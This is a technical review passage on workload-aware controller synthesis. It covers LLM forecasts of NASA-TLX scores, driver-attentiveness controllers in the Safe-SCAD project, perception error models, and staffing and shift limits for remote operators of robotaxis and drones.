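A controller that assigns tasks would benefit from knowing how demanding a task is before anyone starts it. Kuo and colleagues tested whether agents built on a large language model could forecast NASA-TLX scores. They had 162 people each do one of three kinds of computer task: writing an email from an attachment, buying items on a website, or solving a mystery with the help of a chatbot. Each person did a basic version, a more complex one, and a badly presented one, such as a website that showed item names only when the cursor was on them.

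The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with four prompts. Forecasts were most accurate when the prompt told the agent to imagine itself as a human and to carry out the task before rating it. The table shows the average total of the six ratings, out of 600, with that prompt.

| Task | Rated by | Basic | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| | Agents | 57 | 92 | 112 |
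| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| | Agents | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| | Agents | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The agents correctly predicted that both altered versions would be more demanding than the basic one, but on the website they got the order of the two wrong. A planner using the forecast to pick the lighter of the two would have chosen the badly presented website, which people found the hardest. The agents also reversed the order for the email, although the difference in people's ratings there was not significant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 produced the same reversal on the email task.

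The highest correlation between human and forecast scores was 0.834, for the chatbot task. It was calculated from 54 pairs of averages, one for each combination of scale, version and group of participants. Some of the agreement probably comes from differences between the scales, since it is easy to guess that talking to a chatbot takes more mental than physical effort. A straight-line correction brought the forecasts much closer to the human scale, but Kuo and colleagues seem to have fitted the line to the same scores they used to check it.

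They don't propose to replace studies of human participants. In a POMDP, such a forecast could help set the probability that a task will cause high workload, and observations of the operator's behaviour would then correct that probability. The forecast would describe an average person who had just started work, so a controller would still need observations to find out how an operator was coping in the sixth hour of a shift.

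### A guarantee for a state that nobody sees

Suppose an operator makes mistakes on 2 percent of tasks under low workload and 20 percent under high workload, and the specification allows at most 5 percent. If the controller could observe the operator's workload, it would release tasks only when workload was low, and the proven mistake rate would be 2 percent.

Suppose the controller must instead estimate workload from the operator's last answer, and counts it as low if the answer took less than 1.19 seconds. With the curves from the armour game and workload high half the time, 18 percent of its "low" readings are wrong. The mistake rate is then 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 20 = 5.2 percent, which exceeds the limit. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the controller can observe the operator's workload.

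A controller that uses the belief can avoid this. The expected mistake rate is 2 percent plus 18 percentage points times the probability of high workload, so it stays within the limit if that probability is at most one in six. If the probability is 50 percent before the answer, the operator has to answer within about 0.67 seconds to bring it down to that level. Accounting for this uncertainty lowers throughput, because the controller would release a task after only 29 percent of answers, compared with 52 percent under the simpler rule.

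Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, found the same problem with machine perception. They synthesised controllers as if a neural network's classifications were always right. For a car that alerts an inattentive driver, none of these controllers met the limits on risk and nuisance to the driver. For a robot avoiding collisions, the network recognised 91 percent of collision courses but only 78 percent of clear paths, and the predicted results were too pessimistic.

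Their remedy is to measure the network's error rates on test data and build them into the model. They also check each classification as it is made, for example by testing whether the network's confidence is at least 80 percent. In one set-up, the network recognised a clear path 95 percent of the time when its output passed the check and 50 percent when it did not, so a controller can act more cautiously after a failed check.

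Measured error rates are uncertain too. If a detector misses an overloaded operator in 5 of 100 tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent, and a controller that is safe at 5 percent may not be safe at 11. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore use an uncertain MDP, which has a range for each probability. They prove that the model is cautious enough with high probability, and test the method on automatic braking.

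The error rates may also change over time. Calinescu and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the test data no longer represent the conditions in which the system works. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses this by measuring the network's uncertainty again during operation and synthesising a new controller. The same approach could help when an operator's response times differ between morning and evening.

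All these methods need test cases with known answers. A simulator can supply them for a collision detector because it records where the obstacle was. An operator's true workload cannot be observed directly, so engineers must use a questionnaire score or the difficulty of the task as the right answer, and the error rate measures disagreement with that substitute. One alternative is to predict something that can be observed later, as the network in the car does when it predicts how the driver will respond to a request to take over.

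### The cost of being watched

More signals would improve the estimate, but collecting them means monitoring the operator more closely. The data behind the driver alerts include eye movements, heart rate, sweating, gender, reported stress and whether the driver was using a phone. In one system described by Lagomarsino and colleagues, the robot's objective is to shorten the work cycle, while the person is assumed to minimise stress, which the system estimates from an electrocardiogram.

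Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that designers should address privacy when they write a system's requirements, and should consider the different values of workers and managers. She points to Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to track and assess their performance. A record of each operator's estimated workload could be used the same way, because it also shows who is slow.

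Akash and colleagues' method collects less data than most because it uses only answers and response times, which the game has to handle anyway. Each belief update needs only the latest belief and the latest answer, so a system could delete each answer after using it.

Operators who know they are being monitored may also change their behaviour. They have a reason to answer slowly if slow answers lead to lighter work, and a reason to hurry when overloaded if slow answers count against them at a performance review. In either case, the response-time curves fitted to paid volunteers in a game would no longer describe them. A promise that managers will never see the estimates would protect operators' privacy and remove one reason to hide that they are struggling.

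## Keeping a car's driver attentive, from 2021

Most of the models so far are designed to keep an operator from having too much work. A driver whose car steers itself has too little to do and may be reading or texting when the car needs help.

An automated lane-keeping system keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and matches its speed to the traffic. The United Nations adopted a regulation for such systems in June 2020, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. The driver must stay in the driving seat with the belt fastened, but may do other things. When the system approaches conditions it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically an emergency stop, possibly in a motorway lane.

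In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) synthesise a controller meant to keep the driver ready, so that the car rarely has to stop. Their work is part of the Safe-SCAD project. Lu Feng, lead author of the 2015 drone model, is the project's principal investigator, according to the University of York's page *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*.

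The system runs in a loop. Sensors record the driver and the car, a neural network predicts how the driver would respond to a transition demand, a controller chooses alerts and a speed, and the car applies them.

### Predicting a takeover

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network of the same name to predict three things about a takeover. The network uses the last ten seconds of data from the driver and the car. Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks, smartwatch sensors record heart rate and sweating, and the car supplies its speed, lane position, steering angle and pedal positions. The network also uses the driver's answers to a short survey and what the driver is doing.

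| Prediction | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Driver responds, or doesn't | 96% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% |
| Quality | Swerves one lane round an obstacle, swerves too far, or stays in the blocked lane | 83% |

Earlier predictors of time or quality had reached between 61 and 79 percent accuracy. DeepTake's figures for time and quality are averages of the accuracy for each of the three classes. If accuracy for a class means how often the network is right about whether a case belongs to it, each mistake lowers the accuracy for only two classes, and an average of 83 percent would mean that the network picks the right class in about 75 percent of cases.

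The data came from a simulator with a single 30-inch screen. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 took part, and 17 provided usable data. Each met 45 situations in about an hour while chatting, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic. In 18 situations an alarm warned of a real hazard, in 18 the alarm was false, and in 9 there was a hazard but no alarm. Pakdamanian and colleagues count about 2 million observations, but these come from 765 situations with 2,560 readings each. If the 15 percent they set aside for testing consisted of whole situations, the test set had about 115 of them. The study doesn't show how well DeepTake would predict the behaviour of older drivers, or of anyone several hours into a drive.

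Safe-SCAD uses the predictions and the car's speed to classify the driver's attentiveness into one of three levels. Speed matters because a five-second takeover may be quick enough at 30 km/h but too slow at 60. An *attentive* driver could respond in time even at top speed. An *inattentive* driver has to improve within a fixed period, 15 seconds in a British proposal, or the car must stop. The driver also counts as inattentive if DeepTake predicts no response at all. A *semi-attentive* driver is less ready than an attentive one, but the car doesn't have to stop yet, so the controller has time to act.

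### Searching 281 trillion controllers

In the simplest version, the car has two alerts and two speeds, which give eight combinations. The controller acts whenever the driver's level changes. While the driver is less than attentive, a timer also prompts the controller to try another combination. Once the driver is attentive again, the controller must switch off the alerts and return to normal speed.

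A controller therefore needs one setting for each situation where it has a choice. There are two lower levels of attentiveness and eight combinations that might already be active, so there are 16 settings with eight options each. That makes 8¹⁶, or about 281 trillion, possible controllers.

Calinescu and colleagues model the driver and controller as a continuous-time Markov chain. An MDP moves in steps, but this chain can change state at any moment, at a rate that depends on its present state. If the rates out of a state add up to R, the probability of leaving it within time t is

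1 − e^(−Rt)

The chain has 48 states, one for each combination of attentiveness level, alerts, speed and whether the controller is active. It is *parametric*, meaning that the 16 settings are left as variables. Giving them values produces an ordinary chain without any choices, for which a model checker can compute three expected totals over a drive: nuisance from alerts, progress with the journey, and risk.

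No computer could check every possible controller this way, so a genetic algorithm searches for good ones. It starts with a population of random controllers, scores each one with the model checker, keeps those that do well, and creates new ones by mixing and altering their settings. After many rounds, the remaining controllers approximate the Pareto front. For a four-hour drive, the search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer.

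The scores for each controller are exact within the model, but the Pareto front is approximate because a genetic search may miss better controllers. Fu and Topcu's linear program, by contrast, finds the best policy for the given weights.

Calinescu and colleagues report a population of 7,000 and 1,000 iterations for the search. Taken literally, those settings mean it checked seven million controllers, at 71,000 a second. It probably checked far fewer, because a later search by Calinescu's group had five hours on five processors for at most 200,000 evaluations. Even seven million would be only one in every 40 million possible controllers.

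### One controller on a four-hour drive

The 2021 paper plots the front but does not give the driver's rates or the settings of any particular controller, so the example below uses invented numbers. The alerts are a light and a buzzer, and the speeds are 60 and 30 km/h.

| Driver | Alerts and speed | Average spell | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | None, 60 km/h | 8 min | Becomes semi-attentive |
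| Semi-attentive | None, 60 km/h | 60 s | 50% recover, 50% become inattentive |
| Semi-attentive | Light, either speed | 30 s | 90% recover, 10% become inattentive |
| Inattentive | None, 60 km/h | 60 s | Recovers |
| Inattentive | Light and buzzer, 30 km/h | 10 s | Recovers |

Suppose the controller turns on the light when the driver becomes semi-attentive. After about eight minutes, the driver picks up a phone and the light comes on. Usually the driver looks up and the light goes off. One time in ten, the driver becomes inattentive instead, so the controller adds the buzzer and slows the car to 30 km/h until the driver recovers.

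This controller uses only four of its 16 settings. The other 12 apply to situations that never arise, such as a semi-attentive driver with only the buzzer on. About 69 billion of the 281 trillion controllers therefore behave exactly like this one, which makes the search easier than if only a single one did.

The scores come from multiplying the time spent in each state by a score per minute. Suppose the light alone has a nuisance of 1 per minute, and the light and buzzer together have a nuisance of 5. A semi-attentive driver has a risk of 5 per minute at 60 km/h and 2 at 30 km/h. An inattentive driver has a risk of 60 per minute at the higher speed and 20 at the lower.

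In four hours, the driver becomes semi-attentive about 28 times, for a total of 14.1 minutes. Nearly three of these spells lead to inattention, which lasts 28 seconds in total. Nuisance is therefore 14.1 × 1 + 0.47 × 5 = 16.4, and risk is 14.1 × 5 + 0.47 × 20 = 79.8. The car covers about 240 kilometres because it spends little time at the lower speed.

The table compares this controller with three others. The last column assumes that the car makes an emergency stop whenever the driver is inattentive for more than 15 seconds.

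| Controller | Nuisance | Risk | Distance (km) | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts or slows down | 0 | 884 | 240.0 | 9.8 |
| Waits until the driver is inattentive | 11.0 | 176 | 238.9 | 2.9 |
| Light when semi-attentive | 16.4 | 80 | 239.8 | 0.6 |
| Light and 30 km/h when semi-attentive | 16.4 | 38 | 232.7 | 0.6 |

None of the four controllers is at least as good as another on all three objectives. Even the controller that does nothing belongs on the Pareto front, because no other controller has zero nuisance and full progress. This holds for any rates, provided that every alert causes some nuisance and slowing down always loses progress.

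The top row also shows a gap in the model. A car that stopped ten times on a motorway wouldn't cover 240 kilometres in four hours, but progress depends only on the car's speed setting, and the chain has no state for a stopped car. Calinescu and colleagues define a risk for the stop but don't explain how they include it in the totals. If stops counted against progress, the do-nothing controller would probably no longer be on the Pareto front.

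### What the emergency stop guarantees

The lane-keeping system makes the emergency stop whatever the controller has chosen, so the controller can't trade the stop for comfort or speed. The synthesis trades only the remaining risk against nuisance and progress. Calinescu and colleagues say that DeepTake's accuracy is sufficient for this reason.

The argument is strong because the stop depends on whether the driver takes over after a transition demand, which the car can observe directly. If the network misclassifies an absorbed reader as attentive, the controller fails to issue an alert and the car may later have to stop, but it doesn't hand control to a driver who hasn't responded.

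However, the stop protects less well against a driver who responds badly. Someone who looks up in alarm, grabs the wheel and swerves too far has taken over, so the condition for stopping no longer holds. Pakdamanian and colleagues point out that enough warning doesn't guarantee a safe takeover, and cite research in which drivers needed 40 seconds to stabilise the car. Takeover quality is also DeepTake's least accurate prediction.

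Stopping is also risky, since other drivers may not expect a stationary car in a motorway lane. Calinescu and colleagues treat it as a last resort. In the example, turning on the light early cuts the number of stops from 2.9 to 0.6 per drive, which may be the controller's most useful effect.

### Cars without that fallback

Many cars on sale have only partial automation (Level 2). The car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and deal with anything the car misses. The car can't issue a transition demand for a hazard it hasn't detected. Stopping the car when the driver is inattentive would still help, but only after the monitor detects the lapse. DeepTake uses a ten-second window, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres.

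For such a car, risk can't be just one objective among three. A designer would need a limit such as

Pr(◇ (hazard the car misses ∧ driver inattentive)) ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable probability for one drive. Suppose the car misses a hazard once in ten hours, and the driver and controller behave as in the example with the early light. The probability that a missed hazard coincides with inattention is then about 1 in 1,300 per drive. For semi-attentive spells it is about 1 in 43, so the milder lapses may matter more.

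These figures depend on the driver's rates. If the light fails 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the risk from full inattention rises from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 430. In a car with the fallback, the same error would raise emergency stops from 0.6 to 1.9 per drive, which is unpleasant and somewhat dangerous. Without the fallback, it could invalidate the safety guarantee. Calinescu and colleagues leave Level 2 cars to future work because they involve further uncertainties.

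### Allowing for the network's mistakes

The 2021 controller treats the network's classification as the driver's true level of attentiveness. Calinescu and colleagues planned to correct for this by lowering the level whenever the sensor data fell in a region where they hadn't verified the network as robust, but had not finished that part.

In 2024, Calinescu and colleagues instead built the network's measured error rates into the model, as described earlier. Their driver case has three alerts, a light, a sound and a vibration, and no control over speed. The specification covers a 45-minute trip:

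expected risk ≤ 100
expected nuisance ≤ 6,000

Within these limits, the search minimises both. Risk is now both a constraint and an objective, and the constraint rules out a controller that never acts if that controller's risk is above 100. But the limit applies only to the average trip. The risk scale is also the modeller's own, so 100 doesn't correspond to any known chance of a crash.

The system can run the confidence check described earlier on each classification. It can also check for local robustness, which means that no small change in the sensor data would change the classification.

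Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the synthesis can ignore a useless check. A check that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. In the driver case, the confidence check accounted for nearly all the improvement. Adding the robustness check improved the Pareto front only slightly and raised the computing time per prediction from 0.2 to 110 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a driver's lapse in attention.

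The theorem assumes that the error rates are correct. Calinescu and colleagues estimated them from a quarter of the DeepTake data, which is about 190 points if each situation is one data point. With two checks and three levels, there are 36 probabilities to estimate, so each is based on about five points on average, and some could be far off.

Later work makes fewer assumptions about the network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a separate table of probabilities for each environmental condition. For a driver monitor, the conditions might be day and night, or the first and third hours of a drive. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines shields, which block unsafe actions, with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction replaces a single guess with a set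 of possibilities that contains the truth with a chosen probability. If the set were "attentive or semi-attentive", a car using this idea would have to act safely in both cases.

### What the rules require

The UN regulation requires a lane-keeping system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and attentive. It suggests eye blinking, eye closure and deliberate head or body movements as signs of attention, but manufacturers can choose their own methods. The system must detect within 30 seconds that a driver has become unavailable. The regulation also recommends lights, sounds and vibrations as warnings but doesn't prescribe how to use them, a gap that Safe-SCAD tries to fill.

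In the example, only 5 percent of inattentive spells last at least 30 seconds with the buzzer on, so a system could comply with the limit and still miss most of them. The limit matters more at higher speeds, because in 30 seconds a car travels 500 metres at 60 km/h and nearly 1,100 metres at 130 km/h, the maximum since the UN amended the regulation in 2022.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 also requires ordinary new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers. These warnings work only if the driver responds, because no emergency stop follows if the driver ignores them.

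### Which rates anyone has measured

The model contains two kinds of rate. The controller's rates are easy to obtain because engineers can time the software. For example, a controller that takes 500 milliseconds to act has a rate of 2 per second.

The driver's rates describe how quickly people lose and regain attention under each combination of alerts and speed. With two alerts and two speeds, there are up to 34 rates. Calinescu and colleagues did not measure any of them. They assume that such data are available, and suggest taking them from published studies, experiments or recorders in customers' cars. They also note that experiments on driver behaviour provide little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

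The DeepTake experiment doesn't show how well different alerts restore attention, because it measured responses to a takeover request with a single short tone and didn't compare lights, sounds and vibrations. The effects of the alerts determine which controller is best, but unlike the network's accuracy, they don't come from data.

The form of the model also limits what better data could achieve. The driver's rates depend only on the present state, so the model leaves out fatigue and the vigilance decrement, and the driver is as likely to lapse in the first five minutes of a four-hour drive as in the last five. An alert also works as well the fortieth time as the first, although people often learn to ignore a repeated warning. Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can also startle drivers and raise their stress. Nuisance in the model adds up over the drive but never changes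 how the driver behaves. If it did, the controller might do better to save the buzzer for serious lapses, as the clinic in the earlier example saves its doctor for the hardest cases.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each driver and synthesising a new controller when those rates change, which could capture fatigue indirectly. But in the example, the light comes on only 28 times in four hours. Collecting the 200 cases per condition estimated earlier would take about seven such drives for one alert at one speed, and the driver's habits may have changed by then.

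No published Safe-SCAD result shows that the controller keeps real drivers attentive. In 2021, Calinescu and colleagues planned to test the complete system with people in the DeepTake simulator. The 2024 evaluation instead computes risk and nuisance from the model, and the University of York's summary of the project's main results doesn't include a trial of the controller with drivers. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues make the models, networks and data freely available in *DeepDECS*, so another group could run such a trial. The trial would have to compare the synthesised controller with a simple rule, such as a light after five seconds and a buzzer after ten, and count both the lapses in attention and the drivers who switched the system off.

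## Working limits for remote operators of vehicles and drones, 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a person in a control centre who may be serving dozens of other cars. That person's workload depends on how the company staffs the centre.

In February 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators, including hours per shift, fatigue management and the number of vehicles per operator (Markey, 2026). Four companies gave shift lengths, but none gave a vehicle-to-operator ratio.

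### Monitoring, assisting and driving

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a control centre between two roles. A fleet manager watches many vehicles, handles schedules and emergencies, and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that one person can't do both at once, because understanding what is happening around a single car takes too much attention. Nobody measured this, and they accept that one person might hold both roles in a small fleet.

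*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance, in which the operator supplies information or advice and the vehicle's software drives, from remote driving, in which the operator steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant can finish one request and take another within seconds, whereas a remote driver must stay with one vehicle until the drive ends.

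Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote operators drive. According to its reply to Markey, they may do so only as a last resort, from a near standstill and at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training. Waymo's assistants only answer requests and don't watch the cars, so unlike a fleet manager, they avoid the long watches in which people miss rare signals.

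A slow operator is less dangerous than a mistaken one. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers a request, Aurora's driverless truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Like the emergency stop in the lane-keeping system, this protects better against a missing answer than a wrong one. All seven companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an operator. The senator's staff ask whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether the video was out of date, but not how busy the operator was or how long the shift had lasted.

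### Shifts and breaks

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 h 15 min including lunch, with 6 h 55 min of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
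| Waymo | Examples of 9 hours, including 9 pm to 6 am | Operators log out when tired |

Aurora's weeks alternate between 48 and 36 hours. Markey compares remote operators to airline dispatchers, whom US airlines generally may not schedule for more than ten consecutive hours. Waymo rejects the comparison because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole journey, while a remote assistant answers one question. Waymo's argument is fair on workload but weaker on fatigue, since someone on a 12-hour night shift is awake for a long time when people normally sleep, however light the work.

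May Mobility's rule is the most specific. It sets spells of 75 minutes, and in the laboratory the vigilance decrement is complete in less than half that time. However, operators waiting for an alert have an easier task than laboratory subjects searching for a faint signal. May Mobility gives no evidence for choosing 75 minutes, and the other companies don't justify their hours either.

None of the seven published a measurement of workload. Waymo records whether an agent's answers are correct and how long they take, Motional records how long operators need to connect and resolve a request, and Zoox records how busy its operators are. As noted earlier, operators can be fast and accurate even when their workload is heavy. Waymo also has a wellness programme that assesses "cognitive overload", but it gives no method or results.

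### The average load

A common formula for an operator's utilisation is

U = N × t / T

where N is the number of vehicles per operator, t the time one intervention takes and T the driving time between interventions of one vehicle. With 20 vehicles, two-minute interventions and an hour of driving between them, U is 20 × 2 / 60, or 0.67.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The cars drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,590 of them would be driving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

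The other two quantities are missing, because Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene. Suppose there is one request per ride, which means one every 10 miles or 40 minutes of driving, and it takes an agent 30 seconds. Then

U = 23 × 0.5 / 40 = 0.28

and an average agent is busy for 17 minutes in each hour. Anyone who used all 43 vehicles would get 0.54, because the formula would then count parked cars as if they were driving.

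The published figures also give an upper limit on agent time per ride, without any assumption about requests or speed. Seventy agents supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or 106 seconds per ride, so the average ride must need less than that if the agents are keeping up. Waymo says that an exchange typically lasts only seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The true utilisation may therefore be far below 0.28, in which case the agents' difficulty for much of the day would be boredom.

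### When requests arrive together

If each agent looks after a fixed set of cars and requests come at random, an average of 0.28 means that 28 percent of requests arrive while the agent is busy. Waymo avoids this by pooling its agents, so that any free agent with the right certification takes the next request. Erlang's telephone formula gives the share of requests that have to wait, if handling times vary randomly around their average.

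| Agent time per ride | Utilisation | One agent alone | Five agents sharing | Seventy agents sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.28 | 28% | 2% | Almost none |
| 60 s | 0.57 | 57% | 20% | Almost none |
| 90 s | 0.85 | 85% | 66% | 13% |

A small centre can therefore have constant queues at a utilisation that causes none in a large one. The large centre's advantage shrinks when only a few of its operators may handle a request. At Waymo, only a specialised team in the United States deals with collisions and the police, and Waymo doesn't say how many of its 70 agents are on that team.

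Erlang's formula also assumes that cars request help independently of one another, which isn't true during a storm, a large event or a power cut. Suppose 300 cars request help in the same minute and each request takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so the last cars wait two minutes. The requests take 2.5 hours of agent time out of 1,680 that day, which raises daily utilisation by less than 0.002. If the cause persists and each car sends another request every two minutes, 150 requests arrive per minute and the queue grows until the cause ends.

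In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and Waymo reported that a spike in these requests delayed some of its responses.

Staffing for average demand protects neither operators nor passengers, while staffing for the busiest minute leaves operators idle for the rest of the week. Waymo says it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, which accounts for the Friday evening rush but not for a surge in requests during a power cut.

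### Which vehicle first

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model that rates each vehicle's need for attention from 0 to 10, to help decide the order when several need help at once. A 0 means the planned path is safe and efficient, a 5 that it is safe but inefficient, and a 10 that there is an immediate danger. Each vehicle sends a compact description of the road, nearby objects and its own plan, which takes about 40 kilobytes instead of 25 megabytes of camera images. The model returns the score with a short explanation to help an operator who has just switched from another car.

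The utilisation formula has to include the time that switch takes. If an agent needs 15 seconds to understand the scene before a 30-second task, the utilisation in the example rises from 0.28 to 0.43.

Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent on 1,982 recorded or altered driving situations. They count a failure when the score is below the human-checked label or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed in 12.1 percent of cases, and general-purpose models in 13.6 to 16.1 percent. The definition is more lenient towards high scores because they consider a missed emergency worse than a false alarm, which "mainly increases operator workload". But the failure rate combines scores that are too low with scores that are too high, so a manager can't tell from it how many unnecessary calls the ranking would create. A response takes 4.4 seconds on average, in which a car at 60 km/h travels more than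 70 metres, so the system is better suited to cars that are stopped or about to get stuck than to sudden hazards.

No operators took part in the test. The system ranks only the vehicles and has no information about the people using it, so an operator in the eleventh hour of a shift would get the same list as one who had just arrived. Peng and colleagues plan studies with operators.

### What the rules require

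In the United States, Part 107, introduced in 2016, sets the current rules for drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under these rules most commercial drones may not fly beyond the operator's sight without an individual waiver. Part 107 also forbids one person from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver. It does not limit duty hours, but operators may not fly if they know they have a physical or mental condition that would make it unsafe.

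Part 108 is meant to make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed the rule on 7 August 2025, according to an agency notice, and reopened it for comment in January 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final text to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way, with the rule due on 7 December. Until the government publishes the final rule, the public can't know what it says about duty time or drones per operator, and Part 107 and its waivers continue to apply.

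The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance for cars. Florida requires remote operators to be in the country, and California regulates their training. Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal or state law that explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. On 31 March 2026, his office announced that he was preparing a bill on operators' location, qualifications, communication delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The listed topics did not include duty hours or the number of vehicles per operator.

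When Wolf and colleagues wrote in 2025, German law allowed remote assistance but not remote driving. A regulation permitting remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025, for an initial five years. Remote drivers are largely limited to one vehicle because a person can steer only one at a time. Duty time matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance because the driver has to concentrate without a break for the whole trip.

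Shi and colleagues draw on the British guide BSI Flex 1887 (2024) for terminology. It uses "remote operation" as the general term and places the remote driver outside the vehicle. The guide can recommend working practices, but a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

### A fixed limit or one that adapts

A fixed limit such as May Mobility's is easy to audit because an inspector needs only operators' login and logout times. The company can also calculate in advance how many extra staff it needs. With ten minutes of rest for every 75 minutes of work, keeping 70 seats occupied requires about nine extra people, not counting cover for lunch breaks.

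But the 75-minute limit is the same for every operator. If one operator starts to make more mistakes after 40 minutes and another after two hours, the first works the last 35 minutes of every spell in poor condition, and the second rests long before it is necessary. A policy that responded to each operator's state could give the first a break after 40 minutes and the second after two hours.

It could do so only if it recognised their state. A model based on response times would give constant breaks to the slow, careful operator described earlier and none to someone quick but careless. The model could also go out of date. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026, because its cars learned to avoid them. Response-time curves fitted to the old mix of requests would no longer match the work.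 The same change undermines a fixed ratio of vehicles to operators, because if cars send fewer but harder requests, 43 vehicles per agent may be a lighter or heavier load than before.

One compromise is to keep the fixed limit as a ceiling and use the model only to shorten a spell. If the model fails to detect that the first operator is tired, that operator still rests at 75 minutes. The second operator loses the extra 45 minutes of work in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a human model.

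The companies already adapt to operators in simple ways. May Mobility's operators fill in a questionnaire before each shift, and managers remove anyone they judge too tired from duty without a penalty. Waymo takes agents out of the pool as soon as they log out. Tesla has software to detect inattention and excuses operators who report fatigue, but also says that drowsy or fatigued driving may lead to dismissal. Operators who fear dismissal have a reason not to report fatigue, so a controller that relied on such reports would underestimate it.

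No deployed fleet is known to use a synthesised controller that accounts for operator workload. None of the seven companies describes one, although several withhold their internal procedures as trade secrets. Zoox comes closest, monitoring how busy its operators are in real time and, if necessary, making fewer robotaxis available, bringing in more staff or transferring sessions to another centre. Holding tasks back, as the queue models do, doesn't work for a car stopped in traffic, so Zoox reduces future requests to operators instead. That probably takes effect too slowly for a sudden burst, since cars already carrying passengers have to finish their trips.

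Zoox publishes neither its threshold nor a proof that the rule keeps operators below it. Synthesis could supply both, given a model of the fleet that includes request rates by time of day and handling times for each kind of request. Waymo records request rates and handling times but keeps the figures confidential.
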